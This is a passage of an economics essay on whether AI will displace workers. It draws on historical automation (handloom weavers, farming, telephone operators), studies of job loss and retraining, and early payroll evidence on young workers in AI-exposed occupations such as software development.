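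The 319,000 figure measures how far employment in the relevant trades has risen above the normal trend in construction, not how many people work on building sites. It can rise when a plumber leaves a housebuilder for a data-centre contractor, even though construction as a whole has gained no workers.

Even so, there is good evidence that employers are short of these skills. The jobs website Indeed finds that data centres offer about 40 per cent more pay than other employers for installing and maintaining equipment. Average hourly earnings at electrical contractors rose by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June 2026. The wage premium in the census data also came from a shortage of skills, though the skills that data centres and electrical contractors need are old ones.

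Hiring linked to data centres now matters to the whole labour market. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, but specialist contractors working on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. If companies stopped building data centres, employment in both groups would probably fall, as would The Economist's figure of one million.

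Fortune cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, that the boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent jobs running the finished centres, or about one permanent job for every seven temporary ones. Some of the builders will find similar work, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects utilities to grow faster than any other large sector up to 2035. Electricians, for example, can wire power stations or hospitals instead, though perhaps without the extra 40 per cent in pay.

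## What earlier automation shows

Historians and economists have traced in detail what happened to people whose jobs disappeared in three earlier waves of automation: British cotton weaving, American farming and American telephone exchanges. Counts of new job titles do not measure what happened to these workers.

### Handloom weavers

The British cotton industry mechanised spinning, which turns raw cotton into yarn, some forty years before it mechanised weaving. The two changes had almost opposite effects on workers, as *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes.

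In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours. Many people who had spun at home lost that income, but cheap yarn had set off a rush into weaving, as Marx noted, and many of them joined it. They could learn the trade easily and work at home on an inexpensive loom. The number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the best years, before 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

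The power loom then mechanised weaving too. At first it was hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
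| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |

In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, the amount fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

The power loom can explain only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820, because factories then employed just 11,000 weavers. The trade was easy to enter, and the number of handloom weavers had grown by 30 per cent since 1806, so competition among them was probably also lowering their pay. After 1820 the power loom caused more of the fall.

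Between 200,000 and 250,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s, some of them for 14 to 16 hours a day. Some stayed because they hated the factory, where an overseer would decide when they worked. Many had no other work to go to, because machines already did the spinning and the cotton factories did not begin hiring on a large scale until the 1820s.

The new jobs in factory weaving were far fewer than the old ones, required less skill and mostly went to women and children, whom owners could pay less. It is less clear how much skill the weavers lost, because Acemoglu and Johnson call them skilled artisans but also write that the trade needed little established expertise. The weavers' clearest losses were a good income and control over their own day.

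### Engels' pause

Britain avoided mass unemployment in these decades because growing industries took on more workers, but wages hardly rose. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1844. Allen's figures for Great Britain are average annual growth rates.

| | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
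| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Average wages did not begin to rise until 1830, when someone who had started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker grew by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, and recovered by 1900.

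Allen explains both the pause and its end by the supply of capital.

1. The new inventions needed factories and machines, so demand for capital rose. The return on it went from about 10 per cent a year to more than 20.
2. The extra income went to owners of capital, and the country's savings came out of their income.
3. Those savings paid for more factories and machines, but until about 1830 capital per worker grew slowly.
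4. Once investment had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose in line with productivity.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also allows wages to recover as investors build more machines. In Britain the recovery took most of a working lifetime.

Other historians put more weight on bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and tariffs on imported grain kept it expensive until 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson stress new tasks, which they think became widespread only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created jobs in design, repair and office work. They also point to politics, since fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Wages grew faster after workers gained votes and unions, but so much else changed at about the same time that the effects are hard to separate.

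The economic historian Gregory Clark argues that there was no pause in real wage growth. He calculates that wages rose faster, and output more slowly, than in the figures Allen uses. But Acemoglu and Johnson note that even Clark's series has little or no rise in real wages until well into the 1810s. The evidence for a pause is therefore good, and the main uncertainty is whether it lasted two decades or four.

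### American farming

American farming lost a much larger share of the workforce, but over a longer time. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* puts the share of American workers in farming at 41 per cent in 1900, 16 per cent in 1945, 4 per cent in 1970 and 2 per cent in 2000.

Acemoglu and Restrepo report in *Automation and New Tasks* that labour's share of farm income fell from 33 per cent to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread. They interpret this as a strong displacement effect. Farming then made up about a third of the economy, so the fall could have reduced the demand for labour nationally.

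Demand for labour rose instead, for two reasons. Production shifted from farming to industry, which paid a much larger share of its income to workers. Industry's labour share also grew, from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890, as it created new jobs. With labour shares of 17 per cent in farming and 55 per cent in industry, each dollar of income that moved to industry added 38 cents to wages. Neither the invented weaving economy nor Lancashire in 1820 had such an industry to absorb its workers.

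Many of the first replacement jobs were in factories making farm equipment and cotton goods. American manufacturers standardised parts and processes so that people without much training could do technical work, which made it easier for farmhands to move into factory jobs. Clerical jobs in trade and manufacturing, which needed more schooling, came later.

It is less clear how many farmers changed occupation in mid-career, because the shift could also happen between generations. From 1950 to 2000 the number of self-employed farmers and relatives working with them fell from 7.6 million to 2.06 million, an average of 2.6 per cent a year. If people farm for about 45 years and their ages are evenly spread, retirement alone removes 2.2 per cent a year. So if few children had taken over the farm, most of the fall could have happened without anyone leaving early. In practice some children did take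 over, and the decline was steepest in the first decades after the war, so many farmers must have left before they were old. Even so, a change is much easier when it takes fifty years instead of ten, because retirement can account for more of it.

### Telephone operators

The telephone company AT&T was the largest employer of women in the United States in the 1910s. Its operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. They were nearly all young, white and American-born, and the company expected good eyesight, clear handwriting, quick arithmetic and usually a high-school education. In 1920 about 4 per cent of working women in that group were operators, and because turnover was high, perhaps one in seven of those born around 1900 did the job at some point.

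Dial telephones let callers make their own local connections. Each city switched to them within minutes on a particular day, and the dates varied for reasons that had little to do with local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and the similar town of Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this variation to measure how dialling affected workers. They collected the dates from company archives and newspapers, and compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not.

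The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a city switched. The researchers wanted to find out what happened to the women who had done the job, but women are hard to follow across censuses because most changed their surname when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, allowing for what happened to similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

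Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of roughly a third from the usual rate. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less, and were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These pay figures use each occupation's typical earnings in 1940, so they miss any fall in a woman's pay within the same occupation.

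An official survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced telephone operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants, and 27 were not working. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed, and now earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Women aged 16 to 25 were as likely to have a job as they would have been without the switch. For every 15 operator jobs that disappeared, this group gained about five jobs as typists and secretaries and eight in restaurants. The secretarial jobs paid about as well as operator jobs and required similar skill, but the restaurant jobs paid less and required less skill. Those aged 21 to 25 got more of the secretarial jobs, while teenagers mostly went into restaurants.

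The finding on total employment is less certain than it sounds. Only 1 or 2 per cent of young women were operators, and the margin of error on the change in young women's employment is about as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work is better evidence that other employers hired young women.

The dial telephone did not lead those employers to hire by making the economy richer. Telephone companies generally raised their rates when they switched, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone. The switch was close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had never employed a secretary before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some of these employers had wanted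 such staff all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them.

This recovery depended on a healthy economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell after the switch. Their employment also held up less well in manufacturing cities, where the main employers mostly hired men. The operators also belonged to a group with more job options than most. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and many other employers barred Black women from office work, so a displaced group with fewer options might have fared worse.

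### The argument from precedent

Optimists about AI often rely on a short argument from cases like these.

1. Past automation did not leave lasting mass unemployment.
2. AI is like past automation in the respects that kept people employed.
3. So AI will not leave lasting mass unemployment.

The first premise is well supported, and even Susskind, who doubts the conclusion, accepts it. But it is narrower than people often suggest. According to Quartz's headline, every wave of automation created more jobs than it destroyed, but none of the three cases shows that. In the telephone study, dialling destroyed jobs and unrelated employers created others. The premise also covers only unemployment, so it doesn't rule out losses like those of the weavers who kept working at their looms for a quarter of their old income.

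During Britain's Industrial Revolution, the prediction that new work would absorb workers displaced by machines held for the country's total number of jobs but failed badly for weavers, whose work was mechanised after spinning. After the Lancashire riots of 1779, workers stopped attacking spinning machines because weaving soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced. According to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, many economists of the day concluded that machinery would be "a similarly painless process in every case". Ricardo agreed, writing to a critic in 1817 that no new machine entirely replaces human labour. Within a few years the weavers' pay had collapsed, and he changed his mind.

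### How much a few cases can prove

Three or four waves of automation are too few to justify, by themselves, much confidence about the next one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for a sequence about which we know nothing else: after *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is 1 / (*n* + 2). After three waves without mass unemployment, the chance that the fourth causes it is one in five. After ten, the chance for the next is still one in twelve. These figures are not a forecast, since we know a good deal else about AI.

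The cases are also connected. American industry grew partly because farming released workers and made food cheap, so the decline in farm work and the growth of industry were parts of the same change. Telephone operators lost their jobs just as offices were hiring women in large numbers. In each case workers moved into a part of the economy that was growing for other reasons, and the pattern could end if no other part were growing.

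Schooling also helped. American women born in 1890 spent an average of just over 8 years in school, and those born in 1925 nearly 11. Without that change, fewer of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators could have become secretaries. But electrification in early twentieth-century Sweden created jobs for people with only primary schooling, according to a study cited by Quartz. Computers, by contrast, favoured the better educated and reduced the number of mid-level jobs. It is therefore unclear from this record whether the next set of jobs will suit the workers who need them.

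War and policy also shaped the outcomes. The census research found that war factories spread new kinds of work to American counties in the 1940s, while in Britain the Napoleonic Wars worsened a bad period for wages. The telephone study suggests that total spending matters too, since the same machine reduced employment in depressed cities but not in others. An optimist can answer that governments now know much more about preventing slumps. That is a reason to expect a good outcome if governments act on that knowledge, but history doesn't guarantee one.

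### The scare of the 1960s

A well-known false alarm about automation came in the United States in the early 1960s. Unemployment averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961, and many people blamed machines. President John F. Kennedy said the main domestic challenge of the decade was to keep people employed while machines replaced them. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It warned that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour, and it proposed a guaranteed income for everyone.

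Unemployment then fell to 3.8 per cent in 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. Johnson's national commission on automation reported in 1966 that too little spending in the economy, not faster technical progress, had caused the earlier unemployment. By then, a large tax cut in 1964 and the Vietnam War had greatly increased spending.

The alarmists had mistaken a weak economy for a permanent change and overestimated what machines could do. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who did not expect mass unemployment, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not do most of it.

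The alarmists were right that machines were taking over a lot of work, but they missed the new tasks that, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, made up for almost all of it. The commission still recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for families.

The false alarm of the 1960s is a good reason to distrust anyone who blames machines for rising unemployment, or for the weak hiring of the past few years, without first checking the state of the economy. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if Simon's prediction came true, because that prediction did not come true then.

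### Whether earlier machines left thinking to people

The strongest challenge to the second premise, that AI resembles earlier automation, comes from the history of that automation. Quartz argues that each earlier wave took over specific, limited tasks and left judgment, creativity and ambiguous problems to people, so displaced workers could move into other work.

Earlier machines mostly left mental work to people, though they did take over some of it. Telephone operators needed attention, memory and quick arithmetic, and the dial exchange replaced all three. Office computers took over bookkeeping, filing and scheduling. People mostly kept the mental work for which nobody could write down a complete procedure. Dial exchanges, for instance, still needed operators for long-distance and emergency calls, and those jobs went to older and better-trained women.

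Spinning machines created good jobs in the cotton industry because weaving, the next stage, was still done by hand. When power looms later mechanized weaving, they did not create similar jobs, because spinning was already done by machine. Displaced workers have done better when there was more related work that machines could not yet do. AI systems that work without a written procedure can do tasks that earlier machines could not, in many occupations at once.

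AI may also spread at a different speed from earlier automation. AT&T took nearly a century to automate switching after the technology was invented (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). In their later study, Feigenbaum and Gross expect most of today's automation to come more gradually than a city's overnight switch to dialling, which would give young people time to choose other careers. Firms may well take years to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity. But they can install a new AI model without rebuilding an exchange, and young people can't easily plan careers around machines whose abilities change before they qualify.

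An optimist can accept all of this and still expect people to keep their jobs, perhaps because they remain cheaper than machines at some tasks or because customers want a person to do the work. These arguments need their own evidence about AI, because the history of looms, tractors and dial telephones does not test them.

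## Whether displaced workers can move into the new skilled jobs

Even if AI leaves plenty of skilled work for people, the workers it displaces may get little of it and may fare no better than the telephone operators did. Economists now have better records of what else people lose when they lose a job, what keeps them out of growing occupations and how much retraining helps.

### Earnings after a lost job

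The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million Americans who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. Their employer had closed, moved, abolished their position or run short of work. The survey doesn't record whether a machine was the cause, so its definition of "displaced" is wider than the one used by economists who study automation. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent of these people were working again, 18.3 per cent were unemployed and 15.7 per cent had left the labour force. The share back at work was 72.9 per cent at ages 25 to 54 and 57.3 per cent at 55 to 64. Managers and professionals were about as likely to be working again as service workers.

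Among people who had lost one full-time job and found another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before. Two years earlier the figure was 62 per cent. Hiring was weak in 2025, which may explain the drop even if AI played no part.

Men who lose steady jobs in mass layoffs earn less for years afterwards. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed such men using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Over the 20 years after the layoff, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. These totals give less weight to later losses, counting a dollar lost ten years after the layoff as about 61 cents.

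Workers seem to fare worse when technology displaces them than when they lose their jobs for other reasons. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that Goldman Sachs economists tracked more than 20,000 Americans and identified those who lost jobs in the occupations that technology was shrinking fastest. Over the following decade, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Younger, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much as the rest. The economists classified workers by occupation, not by why each person lost their job, so some would have lost their jobs anyway.

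Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. To measure that change, they used online job advertisements to see how quickly employers in each occupation added computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017. Workers who lost jobs in the occupations that changed fastest lost the most pay. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job at a firm that still uses old software might find that other firms hiring bookkeepers want skills she doesn't have, and take a worse-paid job where her old skills are still useful.

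### Skills and credentials

In the McKinsey Global Institute's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that by 2035 automation could reduce demand for labour in the United States by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth adds more than 40 million. Much of the change would happen within occupations, but about 11 million people, 7 per cent of workers, might have to leave a shrinking occupation for a different one. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers automate and how that affects their demand for labour.

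The researchers then graded possible moves between occupations by whether the new occupation is growing, how many of its skills the worker already has, how its pay compares, and how long it takes to get any credential the law requires. A "direct" path leads to a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of pay. Only about 1.6 million of the 11 million workers, or one in seven, have such a path. Almost half have only what McKinsey calls an "unpaved" path, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials.

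McKinsey describes these figures as the results of a model, not measurements. The surplus of new jobs is fragile. It would disappear if growth created about an eighth fewer jobs than expected, and the researchers count on AI creating some jobs that nobody can yet name. The grades also apply to occupations, not to individual workers, so a 60-year-old with no savings gets the same grade as a 25-year-old colleague.

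Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, gives three examples of such moves.

| Move | Overlap with the new job | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | About 58% | Many employers want a degree and a professional certificate |
| Packager to production fabrication | About 52% | Learning mechanical assembly and specific machines |
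| Dishwasher to home health aide | About 20% | A month of instruction, and many employers want more |

The assistant could already do more than half of a much better-paid job, but may have to spend several years and thousands of dollars to prove it. The dishwasher can qualify quickly for healthcare support work, but a growing occupation can be easy to enter because it isn't very skilled, and 92 per cent of healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale.

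McKinsey found that about 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential, but that figure includes jobs where employers merely prefer one. The law demands a credential in about 38 per cent of growing jobs, and employers choose to ask for one in another 47 per cent. More than half of these requirements are therefore hiring habits. Catlin thinks habits are easier to change than laws, but this one has been slow to change. Researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute calculated in 2024 that employers' much-publicised decisions to drop degree requirements had affected fewer than one in 700 hires the year before. Shorter qualifications may be a more practical route, and Strohl (2026), in *The Role of Nondegree Credentials in Education and Training*, reports that more than a third of American workers already hold one.

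### Place, savings and identity

About 76 per cent of the growing jobs cannot be done from home, according to *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026). A clerk whose town has no new hospital or building site would have to move house as well as change occupation. McKinsey expects about 770,000 people a year to switch to a different field, 3.6 times the usual number. Slightly more did so each year between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage, but that surge was brief and employers were desperate for staff, whereas McKinsey expects the coming shift to last a decade.

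Lower-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid ones to need a new occupation, and they are the least able to afford the months without wages that a course may require. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) combined savings, age, transferable skills and the density of local jobs into an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. They compared this index with how many of each occupation's tasks AI could help with or perform. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerks and administrative staff, have high exposure and very low capacity to adapt.

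The index may overstate how easily displaced lawyers and managers could find new work, because it draws on past job losses, when people with analytical skills could usually find other analytical work that machines had not reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that since chatbots arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others. Education has not always protected people either. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which graduates' wages fell by 20 per cent after a job loss and high-school dropouts' by only 3 per cent, but also Swedish research that found the opposite pattern.

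The best evidence on identity as a barrier to changing jobs comes from research unrelated to AI. For *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?* (2023), the economist Suanna Oh offered casual labourers in rural India real jobs that included tasks associated with different castes. In one experiment, 43 per cent refused to spend ten minutes on a task linked to another caste, even in private and for ten times their daily wage. Caste is a much stronger force than a redundant manager's pride, so the figure is a poor guide to how many office workers would refuse to become care assistants. But the experiment shows that higher pay may not be enough to fill a job that people think is beneath them.

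### What employers expect

For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies how they expect their workforce to change by 2032. From their answers, it estimated that 217 million jobs will appear worldwide and 128 million will disappear, a net gain of 89 million, or 6 per cent of the employment the estimate covers.

That percentage implies a total of about 1.5 billion jobs. The surveyed employers have just over 24 million staff, less than 2 per cent of that total, so the estimate assumes that everyone else will behave much as these large companies expect to. This is a big assumption because the largest gain, 12 million jobs, is among agricultural workers, many of whom work on small farms. The survey measures expectations, and employers have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2032.

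AI accounts for very little of the expected net gain of 89 million jobs. Gibson (2026) reports in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* that employers expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million. The Forum puts the net gain from AI at 0.4 million, calculated before rounding, while growing working-age populations add 11.2 million.

In the survey, 44 per cent of the roles most similar to a shrinking role are also shrinking. Employers expect 11 million fewer cashiers, and none of the similar occupations in the survey is growing. More than half of the growing roles combine three or more broad groups of skills, compared with 14 per cent of the shrinking ones.

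Employers also expect 64 of every 100 workers to need training by 2032. They plan to train 31 in their present jobs and move 19 to new ones, which leaves 14 who will probably get no training, up from 11 in 2025. These 14, about one worker in seven, are a different group from McKinsey's one in seven, who are the Americans with an easy move ahead of them.

### What retraining has achieved

People who retrain after losing a job tend to do better than those who don't. In Goldman's data, those who took a vocational or technical course within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. But people who sign up for courses may be healthier or more determined to begin with. Assigning people to training at random removes that difference.

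The largest American trial of this kind began in 2008 and covered more than 34,000 people in 28 areas. The Department of Labor's final report on it is *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). One group could use only basic services such as job listings. A second also got one-to-one help from staff with assessing skills and planning a search, and a third could apply for training money as well. D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, report that the one-to-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 a person, or 7 to 20 per cent, over the follow-up period. The offer of training money produced no clear further gain within 30 months. That is a short time to judge training, since people earn less while they study. Many people in the other groups also found courses elsewhere, which made the groups less different.

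Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, found a much better result in records of the same federal programmes from 2012 to 2023. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI later earned about $1,470 more a quarter than their matches, roughly 15 per cent of the average trainee's previous earnings. Those who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained only $1,040 a quarter.

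The contrast with the trial probably has several causes. Staff decide who gets training, and they may favour the people most likely to succeed. Hyman and colleagues included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters after the programme, so their estimate excludes those who retrained and still found no work. Most of the gain came from recent years, when employers were short of staff. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), another study of the federal programme, rejects AI exposure as a measure for this purpose, partly because AI had little or no effect on jobs before 2023. Hyman and colleagues' result is therefore mainly evidence about moving out of routine office work.

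Training works better when it prepares people for particular vacancies. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that teach low-paid workers the skills for one growing local industry, such as healthcare or computer support. Earnings rose by about an eighth to a third, mostly because people moved into better-paid occupations. However, these programmes test and interview applicants first and turn many away.

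### Wiener's claim about ability

Enough money, time and goodwill could in principle remove all of these barriers. A more pessimistic claim is that many people could never do the new work, however well they were taught. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made this claim in *Cybernetics* (1948). He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the coming automation of routine mental work, as skilled carpenters had survived the factory. But the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Homo Deus* (2016), which warns of a "useless class" of unemployable people. The argument has three premises.

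1. Machines will take over the work that needs only ordinary ability.
2. The work that remains, or that appears, will need much more than ordinary ability.
3. Training can teach people skills, but cannot raise most people's ability that far.
4. Many people will therefore have no work they can do, even if there are vacancies.

The spread of schooling counts against the third premise. About 9 per cent of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. Anyone estimating in 1910 how many people could do office work or technical drawing would have guessed far too low. But that expansion took a generation and reached children, so it is weaker evidence about what a 50-year-old can learn. Training programmes for particular industries have had good results, but they chose people they expected to succeed, so those results don't settle the question either.

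The second premise does not account for employers splitting a hard job into parts that are easier to teach. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a handful of skilled calculators turned them into simple steps, and 60 to 80 others did the sums. According to the English inventor Charles Babbage, who described the project in 1832, nine-tenths of this last group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. But splitting a job also makes it easier to mechanise. Babbage admired Prony's method so much that he designed a machine to do the additions.

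AI tools may also reduce the skill that a job needs. Hyman and colleagues cite a study of customer service staff in which a chatbot helped less experienced workers catch up with their colleagues. Those workers had already been hired, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot would help a displaced cashier get the job. If it did open the job to many more people, the pay would probably fall, since employers seem to pay extra for scarce expertise in new kinds of work. A job that anyone can do with a chatbot after a week's practice could still employ displaced workers, but it is no longer a skilled job.

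The premise Wiener took most for granted, that machines would take ordinary work first and scientists' work last, may now be the weakest. Most Americans whose work is highly exposed to AI are in occupations where workers tend to have good savings and transferable skills. Employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expect 10 million more construction workers by 2032, and 22 per cent fewer web developers.

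## Software development and other exposed jobs since 2022

Software development was the standard example of a skilled job created by computers, and it takes years to learn. Crane and Soto (2026) calculated for the US Federal Reserve Board, in *AI and Coder Employment*, that American employment in programming-heavy occupations grew by about 4.9 per cent a year in the years before ChatGPT, compared with 1.3 per cent for all private employment.

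AI now does much of the coding in software development, so the occupation is a hard test of the view that new skilled jobs will keep employing people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) chose it for *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* because AI's abilities are most advanced there. Crane and Soto reason that if AI is going to affect the job market substantially, the effect should appear among coders first.

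Economists measure how exposed an occupation's tasks are to AI in several ways. The most common measure uses an OpenAI model's ratings of each occupation's tasks. Another is based on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Crane and Soto classed roughly the top fifth of workers on each measure as "most exposed". Only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other, but both groups included more than 98 per cent of coders. In early 2025 computing and mathematical occupations accounted for over a third of requests to Claude, though only 3.4 per cent of American workers are in those occupations.

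### What each side predicts

Optimists expect that as software gets cheaper, demand for it will grow enough to create more work for developers. TPRI, a research group at Boston University, notes that earlier productivity gains led to lower prices, better software and more developers (TPRI 2026).

Pessimists such as Amodei expect employers to use AI in place of staff, beginning with the most junior.

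| | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer jobs | Growth, as people want much more software | Decline, or much slower growth than before |
| Pay | Steady or rising | Falling, as more people can do the work with AI |
| Entry-level hiring | A recovery when the economy improves | A fall that comes first and keeps going |

Pay is the least reliable of these tests. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson argued that a technology's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Automating the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, so their pay may rise even as jobs disappear. Automating the expert tasks lets more people do the job, so pay may fall.

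### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They first published their results in August 2025, and their latest version runs to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, divided them into fifths, and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

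| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |

For every 100 young people who worked in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in other jobs, so the shortfall is 19 per cent. It was 15 per cent in July 2025.

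Firms created this gap by hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not by dismissing people. Young workers became less likely to leave these jobs after 2022, as they did in other occupations. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how much people in each occupation hand whole tasks to Claude and how much they use it to help with their own work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard step up in handing over whole tasks. Using Claude for help made no clear difference. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is responsible, because neither higher interest rates nor a weak market for graduates would be expected to produce that pattern.

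The gap halves, however, when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. Without this adjustment, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. With it, the difference is 9 points, and the usual margin of error includes zero. Which figure is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, but if the graduate job market weakened for other reasons, the larger figure overstates that effect.

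ADP's customers also differ from American employers as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll records but 2 points in the American Community Survey. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The evidence for a large gap is therefore good for office industries but weak for the country as a whole.

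### Other evidence on hiring

A Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, uses government records of employment by age and industry. Tucker also found a fall in early-career hiring in exposed industries, and little sign that interest rates explain it. But exposed and less exposed industries had begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release.

McCrory, the Anthropic economist who sees no significant effect on the labour market overall, and his colleague Massenkoff found a similar pattern among young people. The blog readysaltedcode reports their estimate that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14 per cent since ChatGPT's release. Until 2024, their rates of entry into exposed and unexposed occupations had moved together. The estimate comes from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household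 survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, which includes few young people in any one occupation.

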